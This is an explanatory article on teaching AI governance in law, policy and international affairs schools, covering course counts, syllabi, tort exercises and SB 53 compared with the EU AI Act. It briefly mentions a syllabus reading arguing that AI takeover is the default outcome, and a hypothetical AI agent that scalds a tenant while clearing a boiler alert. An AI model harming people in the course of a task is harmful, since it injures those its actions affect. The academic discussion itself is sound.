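# Teaching AI governance and policy in law, public policy and international affairs schools

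## The three kinds of school and what they mean by AI governance

AI governance means deciding what people may build and do with artificial intelligence, and checking that they comply. It includes statutes, court rulings, agency rules, technical tests and agreements between states. Much of the teaching happens in professional schools of law, public policy and international affairs, whose graduates often go on to write, interpret or negotiate such rules. In the United States all three teach mainly at graduate level, but in much of the rest of the world law is an undergraduate degree.

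### What the schools train people to do

A law school trains people to advise and represent clients. The main American law degree, the J.D., takes three years full time and is the usual route to the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The LL.M. is a one-year master's in law that many foreign lawyers add to their existing law degree. First-year J.D. students choose almost none of their courses. The University of Chicago Law School (2026) lists nine core first-year courses, including contracts, torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), criminal law and constitutional law, plus a program in legal research and writing. From the second year on, students choose most of their courses, which include lectures on a body of law such as copyright and seminars, small discussion classes that usually end in a paper.

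Every J.D. student must also earn six credits in practical courses. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose council accredits law schools, describes three kinds in *Standard 304. Experiential Courses* (2025). In a clinic, students advise or represent real clients. In a simulation course, they work on facts that a faculty member invents or adopts, and no real client depends on the outcome. In a field placement, they work outside the school under a lawyer or another qualified supervisor, and a faculty member evaluates their learning. Boston University's *Experiential Learning Requirement* lists the clinics and practicums that count toward the six credits.

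Public policy schools train analysts and managers for government and the nonprofit sector. Their two main degrees are the M.P.P. (master of public policy), which leans toward analysis, and the M.P.A. (master of public administration), which leans toward management. The core courses emphasize methods. At the University of Chicago's policy school, they draw on economics, statistics, political science and program evaluation (measuring whether a policy achieved its goals). The M.P.P. at Harvard Kennedy School takes four semesters and at least 72 credits, and students divide their time among the core, an area of concentration, electives and capstone work. A capstone or practicum is a for-credit project for an outside client, a policy school's closest equivalent to a clinic. Harvard Kennedy School's *Policy Analysis Exercise* describes a version in which students write about 40 pages on a problem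 brought to them by a public or nonprofit organization.

Schools of international affairs are harder to define, and even the name of the degree varies. Diplomatic Courier's *International Education and the Millennials* lists a Master of International Affairs, a Master of Arts in Law and Diplomacy, a Master of Science in Foreign Service and more. Graduates go to foreign ministries, international organizations, and companies and charities that work across borders. *Why International Affairs*, from the schools' membership body, the Association of Professional Schools of International Affairs (APSIA), puts knowledge of regions, languages and global trends alongside general skills such as project management. Penn State's *Master of International Affairs* requires 42 credits: 18 in the core, 21 in electives and 3 for a capstone, which can be an internship or a master's paper. Students must also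 document their ability in a foreign language. Since half of the credits are elective, the degree has a lot of room for a new subject if a faculty member wants to teach it.

Students' training affects what they look for in the same proposal. For example, a bill might require AI developers to report serious accidents to a regulator. A law student learns to ask who counts as a developer, which accidents count as serious, and what a court could do to a firm that didn't report one. A policy student would want to know what the reports would cost and whether the regulator has the staff to read them. A student of international affairs might well start with developers abroad, whom the bill can't easily reach. In practice, students' concerns overlap more than this, and students from different schools can study together in cross-listed courses, which two or more departments or schools offer jointly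 for credit.

### What there is to govern

The most familiar kind of AI governance deals with how AI is used, for example when a bank scores loan applicants or a police force matches faces. Its rules apply mainly to whoever uses the system, and many older laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already apply.

Other rules apply to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a regulator who waits to see how it is used may act too late. Laws and company policies therefore rely on evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, which developers or outside testers can run before release.

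A third approach, compute governance, is to oversee AI through the chips and data centers it needs, for example with export controls or reporting duties. This is attractive because anyone can copy software, while advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Lawmakers also use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for the model's capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Training compute is only a rough proxy because a developer with better methods can get more capability from the same number of operations.

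International agreements are the last of the main objects of study, and so far the least developed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. Most other agreements between governments have been declarations with no means of enforcement. Students in this area spend much of their time on how one state would know that another was complying, a question that applies to any treaty.

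Two terms describe the harms that AI governance is meant to prevent. Present-day harms are those already occurring, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and defamation. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, including human extinction, which writers in the field also call existential risk. The first term is defined by when the harm occurs and the second by its size, so they aren't opposites, although people often treat them as rival camps. A large loss of jobs ten years from now would fall under neither. A single rule can also address both. For example, a duty to report accidents would apply to a fraud tool as well as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

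The three kinds of school came to AI governance from different directions. Law schools had taught internet law since the 1990s, amid argument over whether it should be a separate course. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, compared a course on the law of cyberspace to one on "the law of the horse", and said students would do better to learn general rules and apply them. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that the internet had general lessons of its own, above all that software design constrains people much as law does. Policy schools had taught technology policy since the 1970s, when Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment and the hard cases were things like nuclear power. International affairs schools had arms control, and compute governance borrows heavily from its long experience of inspections and of counting things that states would rather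 hide. Law schools also had an older line of work on AI. *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson and Shen, 2021) traces one of the earliest courses to Edwina Rissland, who taught at Harvard Law School between 1985 and 1996. She was interested in putting legal reasoning into a form that a program could use, so her course was a precursor of today's legal software more than of AI regulation.

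### Governing AI and using it

Schools still teach two kinds of AI course. AI-governance courses cover how AI is or should be regulated, overseen or negotiated over, while AI-practice courses cover the use of AI tools in professional work, such as legal research or drafting. Catalogs list both kinds under names like "AI and the law", so students often can't tell from the title which kind a course is.

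DPI-685 at Harvard Kennedy School is a governance course with no prerequisites. Students get a working understanding of how developers train and evaluate models, then study the main legal responses in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere, along with labor markets, national security and the geopolitics of compute. The syllabus covers concerns ranging from privacy and fairness to existential risk. By the end, students should be able to read primary governance documents critically and make proposals of their own.

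*Washington & Lee Requires AI Training Before 1L Classes Begin* (Speck, 2026) describes a practice course that all new students at Washington and Lee University's law school now take before their first ordinary class. The eight-hour, one-credit course is built around Harvey, a commercial AI product for lawyers, and aims to teach students to use such tools competently and check their output. "If AI hallucinates, it's our license on the line," said Josh Fairfield, one of the instructors. This is a real concern of professional ethics, but a student could understand it perfectly without knowing anything about how governments regulate the company behind the tool.

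Some courses teach both AI law and how to build AI tools. In Colarusso's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* at Suffolk University's law school, students argue invented cases, debate AI bills and build AI tools. The rationale is that a functional understanding of the technology helps people judge the law on it. That seems right to a point, but building tools takes time away from studying legislation, and a one-semester course has limited hours.

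### How a new subject gets in

New subjects usually enter a school through one person. Francis Shen introduced the first seminar on law and AI at the University of Minnesota, and Brendan Johnson took it as a student before the two wrote their study together. A single elective needs only a professor to propose it, a curriculum committee or dean to approve it, and one person's teaching time. But it can disappear when that person leaves or loses interest. Many schools seem to have been at this stage until recently. About a quarter of the American law schools that Johnson and Shen surveyed had any course on law and AI by 2020, and half of those had only one.

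The next step is a cluster of courses. The dean matters more here, because someone has to hire teachers or release them from other duties. The University of Chicago Law School formed an AI committee in early 2023. Since then the school has put an AI module into first-year research and writing, added several upper-level courses on AI and the law, and founded a lab where students build tools to improve access to justice. Governance fits most naturally in the upper-level courses, which are elective.

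A school with enough courses can combine them into a certificate or a concentration, usually by a faculty vote. According to Law360 Pulse's *Berkeley Plans AI Certificate Program For Law Students*, the law dean at the University of California, Berkeley said in September 2026 that the university will likely offer a certificate for law students who study legal issues around AI. The dean's reason partly echoes Easterbrook: AI affects everything from intellectual property to free speech, so isolated classes can't cover it. Emory University's law school has a new AI concentration, which Manins (2026), in *Emory Law takes leading role in AI-centric legal education*, presented mainly as preparation for lawyers who will have to deal with AI at work. Similar labels can cover different kinds of program. The "Law & AI Certificate Lab" at the University of California's San Francisco law school, which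 Hill (2026) reported on in *University of California law school offers intensive course on AI*, is a three-day course in building legal tools.

Making a course compulsory is much harder, because it uses credits that every student could have put toward other professors' courses. A few law schools do require a technology course, but these courses seem closer to legal practice than to governance. Washington and Lee's is one example. The University of Georgia's law school now requires one too, under a policy that also covers how students and instructors may use AI, according to Law360's *Ga. Law School's AI Policy Includes Required Course In Tech*.

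Employers probably explain much of this. When Chicago reviewed its curriculum, it consulted alumni, law firm leaders, business leaders, legal technology executives and law firm associates, but its published list includes no regulators or legislators. Firms want new lawyers to use AI well from the first week, and only a minority of those lawyers will ever advise on AI regulation, so a faculty that consults firms will hear much more about using AI in practice than about regulating it.

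Accreditors set the outer limits of the curriculum, which for the J.D. means a set of minimum requirements. Standard 303, in the edition that the ABA (2017) published for 2017–18, requires a course in professional responsibility, some writing and six practical credits, and leaves the great majority of the degree to the school. Even the accreditor finds it difficult to raise these minimums. In 2025 the ABA's legal education council proposed doubling the practical credits to twelve, but it withdrew the proposal that August after fifty-two deans signed a letter asking it to slow down, according to ABA Journal's *ABA Legal Ed council will stand up new committee examining accreditation standards*.

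The council can enforce its rules because most states admit to the bar only graduates of schools it has accredited. Its outgoing chair, Daniel Thies, recalled in Conway's *What Is the Future of Law School Accreditation?* (2026) that over roughly a decade, nine schools closed or lost accreditation after the council took action against them. That power is now in doubt. The supreme courts of Texas and Florida dropped the ABA requirement in January 2026 (Salkin and Rosenblum, 2026, *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education*). The Education Department must also decide by December 23 whether to stop recognizing the council, the only law school accreditor with federal recognition (Blake, 2026, *Law School Accreditation Decision Poses Threat to Veterans, Experts Say*). The council has meanwhile been loosening its own rules, and voted in November to let part-time faculty teach more first-year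 classes (Hill, 2026, *ABA Legal Ed council votes to loosen faculty, course requirements*). The direct effect on AI governance teaching is likely to be small, because schools teach the subject mostly in later years and by choice.

Policy schools have a different kind of accreditor, the Network of Schools of Public Policy, Affairs, and Administration (NASPAA). Its *Accreditation Standards for Master's degree programs* (2023) require every graduate to have five broad abilities, such as contributing to the policy process and making decisions based on evidence. AI isn't among them, and the closest the document comes is a passing reference to "emergent technologies". Each program decides which further competencies its mission requires and which to offer as optional specializations. The standards give substantial control over all this to a core faculty of at least five full-time members or their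 equivalent. A policy school could therefore make AI governance compulsory by deciding that its mission requires it, without any change to the national standards.

International affairs schools have no official accreditor, as Diplomatic Courier notes. Members of APSIA, an association of these schools, must show excellence in career-focused graduate teaching, according to Carleton University's *APSIA* page, but this is only a condition of membership. Graduates don't have to take a licensing exam either. Faculty who wanted every student at such a school to take a course on AI would mainly have to persuade their colleagues and the university.

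## How many courses exist and what the counts measure

Johnson and Shen found law-and-AI courses at 26% of American law schools in 2020, and later surveys give figures of 55% and 89%. Teaching about AI has probably grown a lot, but these percentages can't show by how much, because each survey covered a different group of schools and defined an AI course differently.

### Counts of law school courses

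The 2020 count is the oldest and still the most careful. Johnson and Shen searched the online catalogs of 197 law schools for words such as "artificial", "robot" and "technology". They kept any course offered since spring 2016 that spent at least a third of its time on law and AI, judging mainly from course descriptions. They also emailed 75 professors to check their entries. 47% replied, and Johnson and Shen dropped some courses and added others based on the replies. They counted 115 courses at 51 schools. Harvard had nine, and Stanford and Georgetown had eight each. The thirty top-ranked schools offered 68 of the courses, and the bottom hundred offered 12.

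This method misses courses in password-protected listings and courses that only partly cover AI, such as an evidence course with several weeks on deepfakes. Johnson and Shen therefore expected their count to be too low. The five-year window has the opposite effect, because a seminar that ran once in 2016 counts as much as one that runs every year. The count is also out of date, since it ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

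The ABA's *AI and Legal Education Survey Results 2024* reports that 55% of responding law schools offered classes focused primarily on teaching students about AI. An ABA task force sent seven questions to 200 law deans through a mailing list in the winter of 2023–24, and 29 deans or faculty members answered. The 55% therefore represents 16 schools, or 8% of the 200, as the legal technology blog LawSites pointed out. Reuters reported the result as more than half of law schools offering classes on AI.

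The 8% isn't a good estimate either. It is correct only if none of the 171 schools that didn't respond had a course, but Johnson and Shen had found courses at 51 schools about four years earlier. If all 171 had one, the share would be 187 out of 200, or about 94%, so the survey alone is compatible with any share from 8% to 94%.

Narrowing that range requires guessing which schools answered. Deans with a new AI course may well be more likely to reply, because they have something to report. Even a modest response bias of this kind can distort the result. Suppose 60 of the 200 schools, or 30%, had a course. If 16 of those 60 replied, along with 13 of the other 140, the survey would show 55%, even though schools with a course were only about three times as likely to reply as schools without one.

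The task force warned that its results were "not a scientifically reliable measure" of legal education as a whole, but later writers have often omitted this warning. eDiscovery Today's *Law Schools Are Getting Serious* (April 2026) repeated a claim that over 55% of accredited law schools offered dedicated AI courses "as of 2025", and that over 90% were considering or planning changes to their curriculum. These appear to be the ABA's figures with a later date.

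Two law professors, April Dawson of North Carolina Central University and Daniel Linna of Northwestern, keep a list to which professors add their own courses, so it doesn't depend on deans responding. When LawSites went through the list in August 2024, it had 136 professors and more than 100 courses, 99 of them at 62 American law schools. That is the latest published course total. The figure of more than 300 in Hill's *Charging Forward* counts members of the professors' group that Dawson co-founded, not courses. Only group members can see the details, according to beSpacific's *Professors Currently Teaching AI & Law-Related Courses*, so outsiders can't easily update the total.

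The list also has large gaps. LawSites knew of courses at Georgetown that weren't on it. Georgetown, Harvard and Stanford, the three schools with the most courses in 2020, are all missing, while Suffolk leads with seven courses. So the count of 62 schools, or 31% of the total, is a minimum.

The highest figure comes from Bloomberg Law, a legal research and news company, which found that 25 of 28 schools (89%) offered multiple AI-focused courses. ABA Journal's *Law schools beef up artificial intelligence skills training* reported the result, which is based on a questionnaire that schools filled in between October and December 2025. The questionnaire was part of Bloomberg Law's *Law School Innovation Program*, which recognizes schools "doing cutting-edge work". A school with little to show has no reason to enter, so the bias is probably worse here than in the ABA survey.

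The newest source is an archive that Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk's law school and a co-author of the ABA survey, built from schools' public documents. According to LawSites' *New Site from Suffolk Law Dean Andrew Perlman Catalogs AI Policies* (2026), the archive covered 128 of the 196 American law schools by August 2. Sixty-six had optional AI courses or other opportunities, such as clinics and certificates, and 26 had mandatory AI teaching. Perlman used ChatGPT to find and summarize many of the documents and hasn't checked every entry by hand. A school missing from a category may still have something that belongs there. The archive also leaves out individual syllabi, so it is more likely to include a program that a school advertises than one professor's unadvertised seminar.

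| Source | Period | Method | Schools with AI teaching | Share of all US law schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Shen | 2016–2020 | Search of 197 catalogs | 51 | 26% |
| ABA | Winter 2023–24 | Survey of deans, 29 replies | 16 | At least 8% |
| Dawson and Linna's list, from LawSites | August 2024 | Professors list their own courses | 62 | At least 31% |
| Bloomberg Law | Late 2025 | Awards questionnaire, 28 schools | 25 | At least 13% |
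| Perlman's archive, from LawSites | August 2026 | AI-assisted search of public documents | 66 optional, 26 mandatory | At least 34% and 13% |

At least half of American law schools probably teach some kind of AI course by now, but no count has shown this.

### What counts as an AI course

Even a perfect count of "AI courses" would be a poor measure of how many schools teach AI governance, because it would also include courses on how to use AI. It would count both the governance elective described in Santa Clara Law's *NEW Course* (2025) and the reading group on AI tools described in Harvard Law School's *Practical Uses for AI in Law*.

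The ABA survey covered an even broader range of courses. Asked to name classes focused primarily on AI, schools listed electronic discovery (finding and exchanging digital evidence in lawsuits), blockchain, financial technology and quantum technology. Some of these courses may include a week on AI regulation, while others may hardly mention AI.

Johnson and Shen sorted the courses they found by subject. Sixty were overview courses, which surveyed several legal issues that AI raises, and 31 were on AI in legal practice. The rest covered narrower topics such as autonomous vehicles (six courses) and war or national security (five). Practice courses were therefore a clear minority in 2020. The number of overview courses is an imprecise measure of governance teaching, though, since a survey course can easily include a few classes on legal software.

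More recent evidence suggests that law schools lean toward teaching students how to use AI. In the ABA survey, 83% of responding schools gave students a chance to learn to use AI, while 55% offered a class about it. Among Bloomberg Law's 28 schools, the most commonly taught subjects were AI and legal ethics, AI literacy, and AI for legal research and writing. None of these is AI regulation, although legal ethics does cover the rules that bind lawyers.

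### What the new requirements teach

The tilt is strongest in compulsory teaching. In February 2025, Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland began requiring all first-year law students to earn an AI certification. Bloomberg Law's *Case Western Law Requires First-Year Students to Pass AI Seminar* (2025) describes the program as a two-day seminar with hands-on training and a final exam. Mississippi College followed in spring 2026. In Insurance Journal's *Mississippi Law School Among First in Nation to Require AI Education* (2026), its dean said the goal was for students to use the technology effectively and ethically, and to avoid making headlines for taking shortcuts with it.

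Starting with the Class of 2029, UC Law San Francisco will require J.D. students to take an "AI-enabled lawyering lab" in their second year. Over six sessions, students learn which legal tasks suit AI, how to check its output and how to protect confidential information, and they finish by building their own tool. They earn a certificate but no academic credit. Tal Niv, who directs applied innovation at the school, argued that an elective would mostly attract students who already like technology, and that the rest could graduate without a shared foundation.

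*Boyd School of Law Launches New Course on the Responsible Use* (UNLV Boyd School of Law, 2026) describes a required first-year course, new this fall, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Students work with generative tools and with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The instructors also want students to learn when not to use either.

The University of Chicago Law School's 2026 strategy is more cautious about AI tools but has the same subject. The school is piloting a ban on laptops and phones in core first-year classes, along with exams without internet access. But first-year students must learn to use AI in legal research and writing. They write without it first, then use it for research, revision and oral argument practice, and review both the writing and the AI use with their instructors. The strategy describes the school's AI electives as courses on using AI and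 building AI tools. Its three themes are teaching that AI can't easily short-circuit, the human skills of a good lawyer, and responsible use, so AI regulation isn't among them.

A law school can therefore go from no AI teaching to compulsory AI teaching, and rise in every survey, without any student reading an AI statute. A required course reaches a whole year group while a seminar might reach twenty people, so the emphasis on practice is probably greater when counted by students than by courses.

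In a Bloomberg Law survey, 76% of attorneys expected graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated material, and 63% expected them to understand AI-related legal ethics, according to ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*.

Not everyone thinks schools neglect regulation. The Bloomberg Law op-ed *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* divides a full AI education into practice, ethics and regulation, and says schools too often settle for ethics warnings, policy discussions or a standalone course on regulation. Its author has built several required AI courses, including Case Western's, and so has inside knowledge of a number of schools but also a stake in the argument. The three-part division is useful because a survey could ask about each part.

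The largest recent survey of students, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026), collected web responses from 1,874 law students in April, 54% of them in their first year. Its questions covered how often they used AI for academic work, whether their school gave them the AI skills they would need, and how AI would affect early careers. The published results don't show whether students had studied AI regulation or wanted to.

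Of the students surveyed, 35% agreed that their school was giving them the skills they needed, 32% disagreed, and most of the rest were neutral. Among third-year students, 30% agreed, 38% disagreed, 29% were neutral and 3% chose "not applicable". ABA Journal's *Students say law school isn't prepping them to use AI in practice* therefore overstates the result when it concludes that 70% of third-years were left to learn on their own. The survey publisher's parent company sells AI tools to lawyers, and one question asked whether students would accept a job without access to "Fiduciary-Grade AI", the company's trademark. This commercial interest doesn't make the answers false. However, the survey can't show whether students want more teaching on AI governance.

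### Policy and international affairs schools

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI courses in public policy schools. A count could start from NASPAA's *2026-2027 Roster of Accredited Programs* (2026), which lists 215 master's programs at 200 schools, mostly in the United States but also in countries such as China, Brazil and South Korea. The roster leaves out members that haven't gone through accreditation, which is voluntary, so a count based on it alone would miss some schools.

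A 2026 survey of 92 instructors in accredited public affairs programs is the closest thing to recent data, but it describes instructors rather than programs. Several of the 92 could work at the same school, and even if each worked at a different one, they would cover fewer than half of the 200 schools. Instructors interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond.

Other work is less relevant to the question. *Assessing the integration of AI competencies in undergraduate public administration curricula* (Kamukapa, Lubinga and colleagues, 2025) covers selected South African institutions, so both the degree and the country differ. NASPAA's webinar series, *AI as a Cognitive Partner in Public Service Education* (2026), is about teaching with AI. The confusion between governing AI and using it could therefore arise in policy schools too.

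There seems to be no count for international affairs schools. Without an accreditor's roster, APSIA's membership list would be the obvious starting point for a count.

### How to make a sound count

Researchers have already done this kind of work on other subjects without relying on replies from deans. *Law and Public Policy* examined how much law M.P.P. curricula included and found too little. Researchers at NYU Wagner, New York University's school of public service, hand-coded information from schools' websites and combined it with NASPAA's data.

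A team counting AI courses could do the same with a random sample. If it drew 60 of the 196 law schools and classified every AI course at each, the resulting share would have a margin of error of at most about 11 percentage points. The sample would be only about twice as large as the ABA survey's, but the estimate would be far better because that survey's 29 respondents were volunteers. For policy schools, the team could draw from NASPAA's roster and add the unaccredited members.

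Classifying the courses would take more effort because titles are unreliable. The team would need syllabi, and would have to ask professors for any that aren't public. It could keep Johnson and Shen's threshold of a third but apply it separately to governance and practice, so that a course could qualify as one, both or neither. Two people should classify each course independently, and the team should report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If each person labels 80% of courses "practice", they would agree on 68% of them by chance, so 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.69.

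The team should also record whether each course ran that year, how many credits it carried and how many students finished it. Catalogs can keep listing a course long after the professor who taught it has left.

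## The law school course on AI regulation

Law school courses on AI regulation mostly follow one of three designs. The most common seems to be a survey of how legal fields such as copyright, tort and discrimination law apply to AI, with a week or two on each. Other courses work through the statutes written for AI, and a few seminars concentrate on frontier models. Many syllabi mix the three, and much of the content depends on the instructor. George Mason University's law school, for example, ran two quite different courses under the same number and almost the same name within one academic year.

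### What students read and write

In *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Ferraro and Jaffer (2026) planned a survey course of thirteen two-hour classes for ten to twenty students at George Mason in spring 2026. After an introduction to the technology, three classes covered intellectual property, three covered harms such as chatbot injuries and false arrests, and two covered national security and war. The last four covered regulation by the states, the federal government and the European Union.

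In a typical week, which covered discrimination and defamation, students read about fifty pages of court decisions. One was *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a job applicant alleges that hiring software discriminated against him. Another was *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that OpenAI won after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. Grades were based on participation and a single exam, during which students could use their notes and readings but not the internet.

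The course covers so many topics that it leaves little time for any one law. California's SB 53, a statute on frontier developers, got 13 pages in a class that also covered four other state laws. For the EU AI Act, students read a short explainer from the European Parliament and summaries by two professional firms, but the course did not require them to read any article of the Act itself.

*Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Gatto, 2025), taught in fall 2025, was mainly about intellectual property. Students first proposed the class's own rules on using AI. They also drafted an AI policy for a fictitious company and wrote a 10-to-12-page paper on an unsettled legal question. *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, at the University of Texas School of Law, is narrower. It covers consumer protection, competition and content moderation, and ends with an "issue spotter", an exam in which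 students find the legal problems in an invented story.

A course at the University of Houston's law school spends much more time on statutes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Levine and Todd, 2026) lays out 28 classes. Four go through the EU AI Act a group of articles at a time, three cover state and local laws, and two cover federal orders and guidance. In one of the EU classes, students read the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and record keeping. One of the state-law classes pairs two California laws on election deepfakes with the lawsuit against them. A federal judge struck down both laws in 2025. The grade is based on two closed-book exams, a midterm worth about 25% and a final worth about 75%.

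Statutes also go out of date quickly. The fall 2026 syllabus still includes Colorado's AI Act, although a federal magistrate judge froze its enforcement in April, about two months before it was due to take effect. The syllabus includes a warning that the state material may need wholesale revision. The reading list for the EU unit ends at Article 29(a), which appeared in drafts but not in the text adopted in 2024. The list also omits Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. A student could therefore learn a lot about the rules for hiring software without learning the rules for the models underneath it.

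Compliance courses are closely related to courses on AI regulation. In Florida State University College of Law's *AI Governance, Risk Management, and Compliance*, students learn how boards of directors should manage AI risk and what companies must disclose to investors.

Houston also offers the closest thing to a seminar on frontier AI among these schools. Salib's *Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts with policing, discrimination and copyright, then devotes six classes to catastrophe. The first uses technical papers on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. In a later one, students read Ajeya Cotra's argument that AI takeover is the default outcome without specific countermeasures, along with legal scholarship on whether familiar laws can make AI safer. A paper of 10,000 to 12,000 words counts for 80% of the grade. Students may use AI to research and outline it, but must write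 every word of the first draft themselves.

Salib's sample syllabus covers ideas better than it covers current law. It includes an article on SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but not SB 53, which he signed a year later. Harvard Law School's *Debates on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* and an Open Casebook syllabus on catastrophic risk focus more fully on the subject.

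Courses outside the United States can have a different place in the degree. Van Brakel's course at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium, *Legal, Ethical and Social Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is compulsory for law master's students who specialize in law and technology, and is also open to criminology students and third-year AI undergraduates. At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Keydar teaches a seminar on AI, democracy and the rule of law, which is closer to constitutional theory than to compliance.

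Few of these courses require technical knowledge. Boston University's *Topics in the Application of AI to the Law* (2026) and Columbia Law School's *S. Law and AI* both explicitly require none. The University of Florida's course covers the technology in more depth, and Nguyen (2025) assigns a deep learning textbook for the technical introduction.

### One accident, three legal claims

Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent run a building's boiler. To clear a fault alert, the agent raises the water temperature, and the water badly scalds a tenant. To work out whether the tenant can make somebody pay, a lawyer splits each possible claim into elements, which are the facts the tenant must prove. If the tenant fails to prove even one, the claim fails. This habit is also useful outside court, because many proposals for regulating AI leave out who would have to prove what.

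For negligence, the tenant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and caused actual harm as a result. A standard way to argue breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant should have taken a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, was less than P × L, the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. If a valve that caps the water temperature costs $200, the chance of a serious scald without one is 1 in 1,000, and the loss would be $500,000, then P × L is $500, which is more than the cost of the valve, so the landlord should have installed it.

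The claim against the agent's developer is harder. Outsiders may be unable to estimate P, the probability of harm, for a system whose behavior changes from one day to the next. The developer will blame the landlord for connecting the agent to a boiler, and the landlord will blame the developer. The agent itself can't be negligent, because the law doesn't treat it as a person with duties. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the tenant gets nothing. Salib's readings include two ways around this: strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took reasonable care, and a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis to treat algorithms as employees, so that companies are liable for what their algorithms do.

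Product liability focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. The tenant must show that the defendant was in the business of selling the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. A defect can lie in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. For a design defect, many American states also require the tenant to show a reasonable alternative design, which here might be a fixed temperature limit or a step where the agent asks a person first. Design defect claims are officially strict liability claims, but in practice this test is close to negligence.

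American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Ferraro and Jaffer assign *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a Florida teenager who had used a chatbot. In May 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed, including all of those that Temple Law students had worked on. It treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested the theory. Even if software counts as a product, American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, so this claim would probably fail if the agent had emptied the tenant's bank account instead. In the European Union, a revised directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

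The third option is a statutory duty. Suppose SB 53 requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework, and the developer skipped a test it had promised there. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the tenant can't. The tenant might still use the violation to support a negligence claim, because breaking a statute in California can create a presumption of negligence. But the violation must have caused the injury, and the injury must be of the kind the legislature meant to prevent. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One scalded tenant almost certainly falls outside that definition. A local plumbing code that capped the temperature of hot water would help the tenant more than SB 53 would.

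All three claims become much weaker as the harm grows. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and nobody can sue after human extinction, a limit that Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* acknowledges. Weil, who teaches torts and a course on law and AI at Touro, still thinks tort law can help. The proposal described in Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

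The punitive damages are meant to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. Suppose an accident injured one person and also revealed a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster is $1 million, so a court could add about that much to the award. The practical objections are serious. Judges and juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Still, the proposal is good seminar material because students can see exactly which rules of ordinary tort law would have to change.

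### Reading a frontier AI law

Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes SB 53 as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI development. Students can ask which companies the statute covers, what they must do and who enforces it, and then ask the same questions about the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
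|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What all of them owe | A transparency report for each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with some exemptions for open-source models |
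| Extra duties | A published safety framework that the developer follows, and summaries of risk assessments for the state | Evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Who enforces | California's attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
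| Start date | January 1, 2026 | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for the Commission's power to fine |

Most of the students' work is applying the statute's definitions. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above SB 53's compute threshold must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework. Students can argue about whether a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model has also "trained" a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training together with that used in later modifications.

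Incident reports are a good exercise because the deadlines are short. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. To work out whether the boiler agent's developer had to report, students must decide whether it lost control of the agent or the agent just did a bad job with the controls that the landlord gave it.

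SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. Ferraro and Jaffer classify it under "Transparency", which seems right. As written, the EU rules go further, since they require developers of the riskiest models to reduce the risks as well as describe them. A code of practice gives developers a way to show compliance. Anka Reuel, who teaches Stanford's shared course with Rob Reich, was one of the code's vice chairs, according to Reich and Reuel.

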